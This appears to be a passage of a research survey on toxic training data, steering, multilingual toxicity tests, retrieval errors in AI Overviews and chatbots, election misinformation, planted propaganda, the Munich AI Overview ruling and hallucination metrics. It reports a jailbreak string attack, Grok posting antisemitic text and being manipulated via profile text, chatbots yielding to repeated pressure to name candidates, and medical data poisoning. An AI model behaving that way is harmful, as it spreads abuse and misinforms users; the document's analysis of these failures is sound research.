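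Li and colleagues expected the added posts to help because of how models store ideas. A model represents an idea such as toxicity roughly as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It has more ideas to store than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Li and colleagues measure the overlap between two ideas as the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between their directions, and they define an idea's "entanglement" as its largest overlap with any other idea.

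Suppose a model's directions for toxicity and medical vocabulary are 60° apart. Their overlap is cos 60°, or 0.5, so pushing the model one step away from toxicity also pushes it half a step away from medical vocabulary. At 80° the overlap is only 0.17, so the same push affects medical vocabulary much less. In a toy model that stored 12 patterns in four dimensions, Li and colleagues found that training on more examples of a rare pattern reduced its overlap with the others.

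The researchers looked for the same effect in Olmo-1B using probes, simple classifiers that use the activity in one part of a model to predict whether the text it is reading is toxic. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the version trained with 25% 4chan posts than in the version trained with none. The 4chan version also had more parts where the probes were very accurate. This matters more than the average because the researchers' steering method changes only the 30 parts with the most accurate probes, shifting their activity away from toxicity as the model writes.

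The next table compares the version trained only on C4 with the version whose training data included 10% 4chan posts, which gave the best results after steering. Toxicity is Perspective API's score, from 0 to 100, for the text each version produced in response to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The penalty is each version's average when predicting ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

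| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Penalty, C4 only | Penalty, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Training on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
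| Training on ranked pairs of answers | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan version was much more toxic than the C4 version, but after any of the treatments it was less toxic. The result for training on ranked pairs is the most relevant to real assistants, because developers commonly use this method and it hardly affected the penalty. However, the pairs came from a general collection and barely changed the C4 version. A company would normally include examples aimed at abuse, which might help a model trained on clean text more.

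The 4chan version's advantage under steering is less clear, because strong steering damaged its predictions more than the C4 version's. It is fairer to compare the two at similar penalties, where they were about equally toxic. Medium steering of the 4chan version gave a toxicity of 14.3 at a penalty of 2.85, and strong steering of the C4 version gave 13.3 at 2.88. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, the same comparison strongly favoured the 4chan version, which scored 8.2 against the C4 version's 19.8.

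Li and colleagues also used an automated attack that searches for character strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded against the 4chan version on 38.5% of 200 requests and against the C4 version on 46%. This 15-request difference could easily be due to chance.

### What the 4chan result leaves open

These models saw between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens, less than a two-hundredth of the Olmo 3 mix. It is unclear whether a model needs a certain proportion of toxic text or a certain amount. The best version had seen roughly two billion tokens from 4chan. If only 0.1% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens were toxic, that would be almost six billion. Even after filtering, a large collection might therefore contain enough abuse for the model to recognise it. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share of toxic text by experiment,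 and toxicity after steering began to rise again when that share exceeded 10%.

Relying on later treatment is also risky. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the steering or train the model further, and an untreated model that has learned from 4chan is worse than one that hasn't. A company that keeps its weights private has more control, so the same training text could suit that company but not a developer that releases its weights.

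The most similar later test is *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). Its models had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 600 billion tokens, far more text than in the earlier test. One version trained only on safe pages. The others also trained on harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger and on conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, either from the start or after 20% or 60% of the training.

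With the usual way of picking words, the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. The models that received the extra material starting 20% or 60% of the way through training were the safest. This supports the idea that a model benefits from some knowledge of what to avoid. But Sam and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, not offensive wording. The model trained only on safe pages also saw none of the refusals, and that alone could explain its result.

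Another experiment from 2026 supports removing toxic text from training data. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used very small models and a collection in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences reduced the models' bias significantly and made their performance slightly worse. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance equally but reduced bias less, so the smaller amount of text does not fully explain the drop in bias. The researchers did not test whether removing toxic sentences made the models harder to correct afterwards, the question Li and colleagues raised.

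Filtering seems to work better against specialised knowledge than against abuse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats left models without that knowledge, even after attempts to restore it. The paper contrasts this with studies of toxicity, where filtering has given less durable protection. A likely reason is that a model can put together an insult from ordinary words but can hardly work out a laboratory method from unrelated pages.

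*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers a similar explanation. If developers filter medical text out of the training data, a model can learn to refuse medical questions by detecting unfamiliar terms. But the words in a toxic sentence are usually familiar from harmless text, so the model has to identify toxicity from how the sentence uses them.

### What safety training leaves in the model

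Developers who leave some abuse in the training text depend on post-training to keep it out of the model's answers. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that current methods mostly suppress toxic output without removing the model's ability to produce it. Further training or a clever prompt can then bring the abuse back. Sam and colleagues cite evidence that even training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety training, so they retested their own models after training them on school mathematics.

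The erasure method is meant to change the internal activity that leads to toxic text, token by token. On the smallest GPT-2, it cut the toxicity score of responses to RealToxicityPrompts from 0.51 to 0.19 and barely affected how well the model predicted Wikipedia text. The improvement also reportedly survived retraining and adaptive attacks better than improvements from methods that only adjust the output. The method may not work as well on leading models, which are much larger.

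Developers may also want a model to learn something useful from abusive text without copying its manner. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model with seven billion weights on 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from a Reddit debating forum. They put an instruction to be mean or harassing in each training prompt. After training, the prompts no longer included the instruction, and four of the five wordings tried led to less harassment than a comparison method did. Presumably the model had learned to connect the abuse with the instruction.

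### Seventeen languages

Most of this work used English. For *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) collected 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Swedish, to see how models behave in languages that safety training covers less. They took most of the prompts from web pages in each language, because translations can miss what is offensive in a particular culture. They found too little toxic text in nine of the languages, so they added translated examples, which made up about a sixth of the set.

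The prompts averaged about 400 tokens, compared with about a dozen in RealToxicityPrompts. Jain and colleagues tested 62 models on a smaller sample of 5,000 prompts per language and generated 10 continuations for each prompt. The table gives the average Perspective API score, from 0 to 1, for three multilingual models, with languages grouped by how much text and other material is available in them.

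| | Most material | Medium | Least material |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
| BLOOMZ (7 billion weights) | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 |

All three models were most toxic in the languages with the least material, but the differences were small, especially for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For that model, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation hardly followed the pattern, at 26%, 29% and 27%. Differences between individual languages were clearer. The models scored lowest for toxicity in Russian and Dutch and produced highly toxic continuations in Hindi and Czech. Jain and colleagues suspect that the models saw little Hindi in pretraining and received little safety training in it.

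Post-training made a much larger difference than language. Across all 62 models, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained as a chat assistant had the lowest average, 0.078, and a base model called Pythia had the highest, 0.328. These two models differ in other ways too, but Jain and colleagues found more generally that post-training reduced toxicity. The method of training on people's preferences made no significant difference.

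These results probably understate the problem for speakers of smaller languages. The test covers only the 17 languages that Perspective API can score, and even those in the group with the least material are fairly well represented online. The classifier may also be less accurate in some languages than others, so part of any gap between Hindi and Dutch could come from the scoring.

Jain and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safety settings turned off, so their figures do not describe a current assistant. Although published in 2026, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* tested an older model, GPT-2, and found that 4.2% of its outputs were toxic. After Perspective API closes, scores for newer models will come from other classifiers and will not be directly comparable with these figures.

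### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily limited what Grok could publish.

xAI apologised on 12 July and said the cause was an update to software around the chatbot, independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours, the update had restored old instructions for Grok to speak bluntly without worrying about offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts when it should have declined to respond. xAI removed the old code and published the new instructions.

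According to this account, the operator's instructions triggered the episode and users' posts supplied much of the hatred. The abuse stopped after xAI changed the instructions, which supports the first claim, but only xAI has the records needed to confirm the details. A few days earlier, xAI had also added a public instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted that instruction on 8 July.

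The explanation does not cover where Grok had learned to write such posts. Microsoft's Tay had often repeated users' words exactly, but Grok composed its own antisemitic insinuations. An instruction to be blunt does not contain those ideas, so Grok had probably learned them from its training text, which very likely included similar posts. Post-training had also failed to prevent offensive output when the model's instructions encouraged it. xAI could end the episode quickly by changing the instructions, but that would not have removed the model's ability to write such posts again.

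Grok caused offence in other languages too. Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026) describes the chatbot's insults and swearing, an investigation by Ankara prosecutors and a letter of concern from Poland to the European Commission. These events took place in July 2025, but the agency published the collection in August 2026. It also summarises warnings from experts that AI systems can reflect errors and prejudices in their data, a cause that xAI's apology did not address.

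In August 2026, according to IBTimes UK (2026), users exploited the text in their own profiles to make Grok post offensive messages.

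## Errors from pages read at the time of answering, 2024–2026

The profile text that led Grok to post offensive messages in August 2026 was something it read while answering, not during training. Many assistants also retrieve web pages while answering. Retrieval helps with facts that are too rare for a model to have learned or too recent to be in its training text, but one bad page can spoil an answer.

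### From question to answer

Suppose a user in Michigan asks an assistant how long she has to register to vote. The model turns her question into one or more search queries, such as "Michigan voter registration deadline 2026". A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the assistant's software adds passages from some of them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer, and the assistant displays links beside it.

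Errors can occur at every step. The search may return a page with the deadline for an earlier election. The model may mistake a forum joke for advice, or confuse a page about Michigan with one about Wisconsin. It may also add something that no page contains, such as a rule that everyone must register in person.

A program that compares the answer with its sources could catch the invented rule about registering in person. It would not flag the outdated deadline, because the page gives that date. To catch that error, the program would have to check whether the page is reliable or find a better one.

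The language of a question can affect which pages a chatbot uses. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit in which six chatbots answered questions about stories from six regional BBC news services, only one of which publishes in English. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia most, and nine of their ten most-cited websites were mainly in English. The chatbots did worse on questions in Hindi. English pages may give different figures from local ones, so an answer can match its source and still be wrong about the story the user read.

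### Glue on pizza and other AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began showing users across the United States AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the ordinary search results. Within days, someone who asked how to stop cheese sliding off pizza got a suggestion to mix an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. The advice came from a joke that a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. Another overview repeated advice from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* to eat at least one small rock a day.

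The glue advice is a copied falsehood, but cleaning the training text alone would not have prevented it, because the model received the joke from the search results along with the user's question. The overview repeated the suggestion without the context of the Reddit thread, where readers could see that the writer was joking.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, responded on 30 May 2024 that AI Overviews generally didn't make things up the way other AI products did. She wrote that their mistakes usually came from misread questions, misread pages or a shortage of good pages. Google then limited the use of satire and forum posts, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of questions.

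Later measurements suggest that Reid was too optimistic about invented claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a Washington University in St. Louis study that found that the linked sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews. A small fraction of these claims were fabricated, and the rest had no citation. Google replied that an overview sometimes draws on several pages and on related searches that the user doesn't see.

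An analysis by the AI company Oumi for the *New York Times* gives a much higher figure. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Oumi found that 91% of the overviews written by Google's Gemini 3 model were correct, but the linked pages did not support 56% of those correct overviews. By these figures, about 40% of the overviews were both correct and supported (0.91 × 0.44).

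Part of the gap between one in nine and 56% may come from the first figure counting claims and the second counting whole answers. If an answer makes five claims, and each has a one in nine chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − (8/9)⁵, or about 45%. The number five is only for illustration, and the calculation treats claims as independent, which real claims are not. An unsupported answer may well be true, but a user can't confirm it by opening the link.

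*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a case in which Google's AI Mode, a version of its search that writes longer answers, confused two former professors. One was a German doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital until June 2026. In August a colleague told him about the answer to a search for his name and the German word for being released from one's duties. It stated that his employer had suspended him, that he had a criminal conviction and that he had been through several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned the other professor.

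The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September also failed, and further searches brought up similar text. A court in Aachen then issued an injunction against the false answers. Each statement in them may have been true of somebody, so a program that only checked whether the statements appeared on the pages might have passed them all. To catch the error, it would also have had to check that the pages were about the same man.

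### Tests of answers about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of AI assistants' answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They checked whether each of more than 3,000 answers was accurate, used its sources properly, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context.

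At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious faults in 31% of answers, such as a missing link or one that did not support the claim. Major inaccuracies appeared in 20%. The 45% includes problems other than inaccuracy, so it is not an error rate, although people often quote it as one. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

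Many of the factual errors were statements that had once been true. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, took part in the study and found inaccuracies in 29% of the answers to its questions. One answer named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him, and another named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had taken over. Web pages had correctly described both men as holding those posts for years. The assistant may have found an old page or relied on what the model learned in training, and readers cannot tell which from the answer alone.

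A smaller BBC study in February 2025 had found problems in 51% of answers, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). In that study, DW reported, 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article cited. These errors arose in writing the answer, since the right article was available. The drop from 51% to 45% in the later study is weak evidence of improvement, because that study covered many more countries and languages.

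The broadcasters had a stake in the result, since assistants can damage their reputations by misquoting them and take readers away from their sites. But the questions about who held office had clear answers, so that stake can hardly explain those errors. The tests used the assistants of mid-2025, which their makers have since replaced.

From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about fake images and false claims circulating online, including stories about wars and the royal family. Several models gave false answers, in some cases after Full Fact had published an article correcting the claim. An accurate page therefore does not guarantee an accurate answer, because the search has to find that page and the model has to base its answer on it rather than on other pages.

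In October, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reported a more systematic test. Every day for ten weeks, the team asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which covers balance and whether an answer spreads misinformation.

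The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive subjects. Their most serious errors involved policies or figures that had changed. They also presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it. This can easily happen with prescription charges, which patients pay in England but not in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, so an accurate page written for patients in England would misinform a patient in Cardiff.

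Repeating a test's questions daily matters because a chatbot can answer the same question wrongly one day and correctly the next, for reasons that include random word choice and changes in the search results. A test that asks each question once can't distinguish a chatbot that is always wrong on one question in ten from one that is wrong a tenth of the time on every question. Asking again would help only users of the second chatbot.

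### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Voting rules are a hard test of retrieval because they differ between states and change between elections. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), by the nonprofit's founder, describes the method.

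The researchers copied popular questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races for governor, the House and the Senate. In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained an inaccurate or outdated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead voters, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Across questions of all kinds, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

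Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers to voting questions, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Claude and Copilot together accounted for three quarters of the clear errors. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes one case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who believes such an error may miss the real deadline.

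For 32% of voting questions in Spanish, the products refused, failed or gave no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

The companies replied to the American public broadcaster NPR, which covered the study in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic pointed out that the researchers had collected some of Claude's answers through Claude's programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that an internal comparison, which outsiders cannot check, had found those answers similar to ones from Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

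In a separate test, NPR pressed five chatbots to say whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but four gave lists of candidates after two or three prompts. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI objected to this test, calling it an attempt to elicit a particular response and unrepresentative of how voters use ChatGPT. That objection does not apply to the questions about deadlines, which came from people's own searches.

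Other studies from 2026 reported higher rates because they counted different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI, which found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. Forum AI also found that 90% of these answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, a rate that is so high because a single fault of any kind counted as a failure.

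A product can also avoid errors in written answers by showing links instead. From about 2 February 2026, Google replaced some of its AI-written answers to questions about elections with lists of links. The States United Democracy Center noticed the change while collecting answers for its study *AI and Elections*. A list of links can't contain an invented deadline, but it has to include the right page. Fewer than half of the study's nearly 1,000 answers from Google and ChatGPT directed voters to their state's official election website.

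Wrong answers don't necessarily leave the public worse informed, because people might otherwise have read something worse or nothing at all. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that about one in eight voters used chatbots for information around a national election, and finds little evidence that this made people less informed. This finding is about the average effect on knowledge of political issues, so a few people could still have missed a deadline because of a bad answer.

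### Text planted for models to find

A web page can mislead a model by accident, as the glue joke did, or because someone published it for that purpose. Governments and their allies have an incentive to publish such pages because a chatbot may repeat their claims to people who would never visit their websites.

NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. According to its *August 2025 Anniversary Progress Report* (2025), the chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers, roughly double the share a year earlier. The total failure rate, which also counts refusals, fell from 49% to 35% because the chatbots had often refused to answer in 2024 but answered every question in August 2025.

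Results for individual chatbots ranged from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for a model from Inflection, according to The Decoder. Perplexity went from debunking every claim in August 2024 to repeating 46.67% of them. Each percentage is based on only 30 answers, so one answer changes it by 3.3 points, and small differences between chatbots mean little. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported an average of more than 28% for 11 chatbots.

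In its best-known audit, published in March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network about a third of the time. The network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. It attracts few human readers, and NewsGuard argued that it was publishing millions of articles to influence AI models.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this explanation in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in August 2025. In their test of four chatbots, only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, sometimes to reject their claims. They concluded that chatbots use such sites mainly when there are no reliable pages on a subject, which is known as a data void. The disagreement is partly due to NewsGuard's choice of claims that the network was already spreading and its use of some prompts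 that asked for the falsehood directly. Its test shows that chatbots can be led to repeat falsehoods, but doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see them.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. Over the whole test, NPR found that the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

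NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries on search pages failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed on most. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links, and that such questions are rare.

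The remaining failures are consistent with both sides' explanations. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed than in those that succeeded, which suggests that such pages contribute to some failures. But a working paper by Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. A propaganda site probably has the most influence on answers about obscure subjects that no journalist has covered, because on famous subjects it competes with thousands of accurate pages.

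According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the chatbots in Forum AI's study cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers about foreign policy. Some of those answers may have reported a government's position without presenting it as true, but readers would still need to know that the government controlled the source.

False text can also enter a model through training, where its effects are harder to remove. In *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues reported that the share of harmful answers rose by 4.8% when they trained models on text in which false medical claims made up only 0.001% of the tokens. The affected models did as well as unaffected ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital relying on those tests would not have noticed the difference.

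The models were experimental and the rise was modest, so the study doesn't show that anyone has corrupted a commercial assistant this way. More usefully, Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of the harmful content by checking the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships. This check works whether a falsehood came from training, a retrieved page or the model itself. But it needs a reliable database, which exists for drugs and diseases but not for recent news.

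### The Munich ruling of 28 May 2026

On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher and the German word for "scam". The AI Overview began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". A second search six days later gave a similar answer. A publishing house with 12 brands sued, along with its subsidiary, which runs the GeraMond imprint (spelled "GeraMont" in the overview).

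The overviews linked the publishers to companies with a reputation for fraud. According to the overviews, the publishers lured customers into unwanted subscriptions, demanded money from people who had already paid and changed names to avoid identification. Munich Regional Court I (2026) banned these claims, as well as claims that customers could not reach the publishers by telephone and did not get the digital content they had paid for.

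None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the disreputable companies. The first link led to a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers, according to an account of the judgment by PPC Land, a news site about online advertising. The German book trade association provided an affidavit that no connection existed. The AI had apparently applied warnings about other companies to the publishers. The connection was therefore invented, although some of the warnings may have been accurate about the companies they described.

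The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the emailed complaint and referred him to an online form, which he used. On 10 February a search still produced similar text. The court heard case 26 O 869/26 on 23 April and granted an interim injunction on 28 May. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats a banned claim.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice has held for years that a search engine only helps people find what others have written, so it is liable only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court gave three reasons for treating AI Overviews differently.

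Google's system wrote its own text, whereas a results page shows links and extracts. The overview answered the query with "Yes", sorted its claims under headings about typical scams and advised readers what to do, a structure that none of the sources had. The court held Google responsible for the result because Google introduced the system and alone controls its algorithms.

The court gave most weight to the fact that the overview contained claims that did not appear in any of the linked pages. Nobody else had made those claims, so the court treated them as Google's own.

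The remaining ground was that the old rules would leave victims without a remedy. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims those sites had never made. And if Google were required to remove only obvious violations, people harmed by a false statement that takes some investigation to disprove would have no effective protection.

Google relied on the decisions that had protected its search engine and its autocomplete suggestions. The Federal Court of Justice had reasoned that nobody could use the internet without search engines, and that a search company can't investigate what strangers write. The Munich court replied that people can manage well with links alone, and that Google could check an overview against its source pages without contacting anyone.

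That comparison would probably have caught the invented connection with the fraudulent companies, but it would not have caught the glue joke, which was on Reddit. The court's reasoning therefore applies best to claims that a model adds, and its application is more debatable when an overview copies a falsehood from a web page.

At the hearing, Google argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can check the links. The court rejected this argument, citing a rule from German press law that a newspaper publisher can be liable for a false headline on the front page even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The overview made sense on its own and carried no warning that it might be unreliable, so most readers had no reason to look further. The court also said that if everyone had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness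 Google claimed for it.

Here the links would have helped only a reader who opened them all and noticed that none contained the accusation. According to The Decoder, studies show that users almost never click on these links. The lack of a warning is an important difference from *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which repeated warnings helped the company win.

The court rejected part of the publishers' case. It refused to ban a claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, because the claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it and the publishers had not shown it to be false. It also refused to ban a statement about unethical sales because neither overview contained it. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and each publisher 10%. Google had already changed its system so the texts no longer appeared, but the court found that the claims could come back.

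On 11 June Google called the decision "not yet final" and said it was reviewing it. Xpert.Digital, a German business site, quotes a statement, apparently from Google, that the company disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* tracker lists the injunction as in force, and no appeal court appears to have published a decision by early December 2026.

Higher courts may still take a different view, and German courts have not all reasoned alike. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a trend towards liability in decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because this one was not false. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, whose answer would carry much more weight than the Munich ruling.

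Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court reached a conclusion more favourable to Google. A perfume maker had complained about AI summaries that compared its products with cheap imitations. According to *LG Berlin II* (Beckmann, 2026), the court held that Google does not steer the content of these summaries and only provides the technical means to present what others have written. This was a trade mark case about whether Google had used the brand names in its own advertising, so it does not directly contradict the Munich ruling. But the two courts described the same kind of product very differently. The summaries in the Berlin case also repeated comparisons that did appear on the web.

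## How often models invented answers in 2026

Errors in answers about news and voting depend partly on which pages the assistant finds. Companies and newspapers also publish general "hallucination rates" for models, and these can differ widely even for the same model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company lowered to 2% the same afternoon. Fortune (2026) found both figures in archived copies and quotes OpenAI as saying that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate of performance. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, measured 51% for the same model.

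OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) examines hallucinations in cases users had flagged, while Artificial Analysis asks difficult factual questions from specialist fields. Artificial Analysis also leaves correct answers out of the denominator, which makes its percentages much higher.

### Three ways to count the same errors

OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two older models show how much the error rate depends on which questions are counted. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right. It was therefore wrong on 26% of all questions, 54% of those it answered (26 out of 48) and 33% of those it did not get right (26 out of 78).

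| | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 76% | 99% |

The share of answered questions that were wrong matters most to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they already have. The last column shows what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer, and o4-mini almost never admitted that it didn't have it. Artificial Analysis uses this kind of rate.

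### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the company's test as 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The topics belong to six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the current definition:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

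Suppose one model gets 45% of the questions right and has a rate of 4.2%. It is wrong on 4.2% of the remaining 55%, or about 2.3% of all questions. Another model gets 50% right but has a rate of 94%, so it is wrong on 47% of all questions, about 20 times as many as the first.

Press reports can make hallucination rates easy to misread. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a 91% hallucination rate for the Google model. The article explained that this rate applied to questions the model couldn't answer, and that the model was still among the most accurate. But a reader who remembers only the percentage may think that nine in ten of its answers are false.

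The rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model gets 80 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 10, its rate is 50%, because it gave a wrong answer to 10 of the 20 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it had declined, its rate rises to 10 out of 19, or 53%, although it makes no more mistakes. Each model's rate therefore covers a different set of questions, and for the best models these are the hardest ones.

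The rate can't show whether a model was guessing, although Artificial Analysis describes it as a model's tendency to guess when it does not know. A model that confidently repeats a misconception from the web gets the same mark as one that makes up an answer, so the rate mixes copied and invented falsehoods. A partly right answer doesn't count as a hallucination, even if the model invented the wrong part.

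The company also publishes a net score from −100 to 100, which adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions. This is the scoring Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the confidence threshold set at 50%.

### The leading models in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, but because the published scores are rounded, its hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

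OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59%, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol has 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra is second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest accuracy scores, the lowest of which is 77%, so neither OpenAI model can have scored above 77%. Astra and Sol must therefore have answered at least 13% and 12% of all questions wrongly, respectively.

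Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of only 4% at medium effort. This means it answered at most about 4% of the questions wrongly, even if it got none right. The table shows these figures alongside the Intelligence Index, the company's overall measure of ability.

| | Intelligence Index | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | About 57% | About 12% |
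| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 62 | 59% | At least 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 4% | At most 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 55% | At least 12% |

Gemini 4 Carbon falls between the two OpenAI models in overall ability, but it abstains far more often. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini's score of 60 comes from its highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* also shows that the company tested Fable with its default fallback, so another model may have answered some questions.

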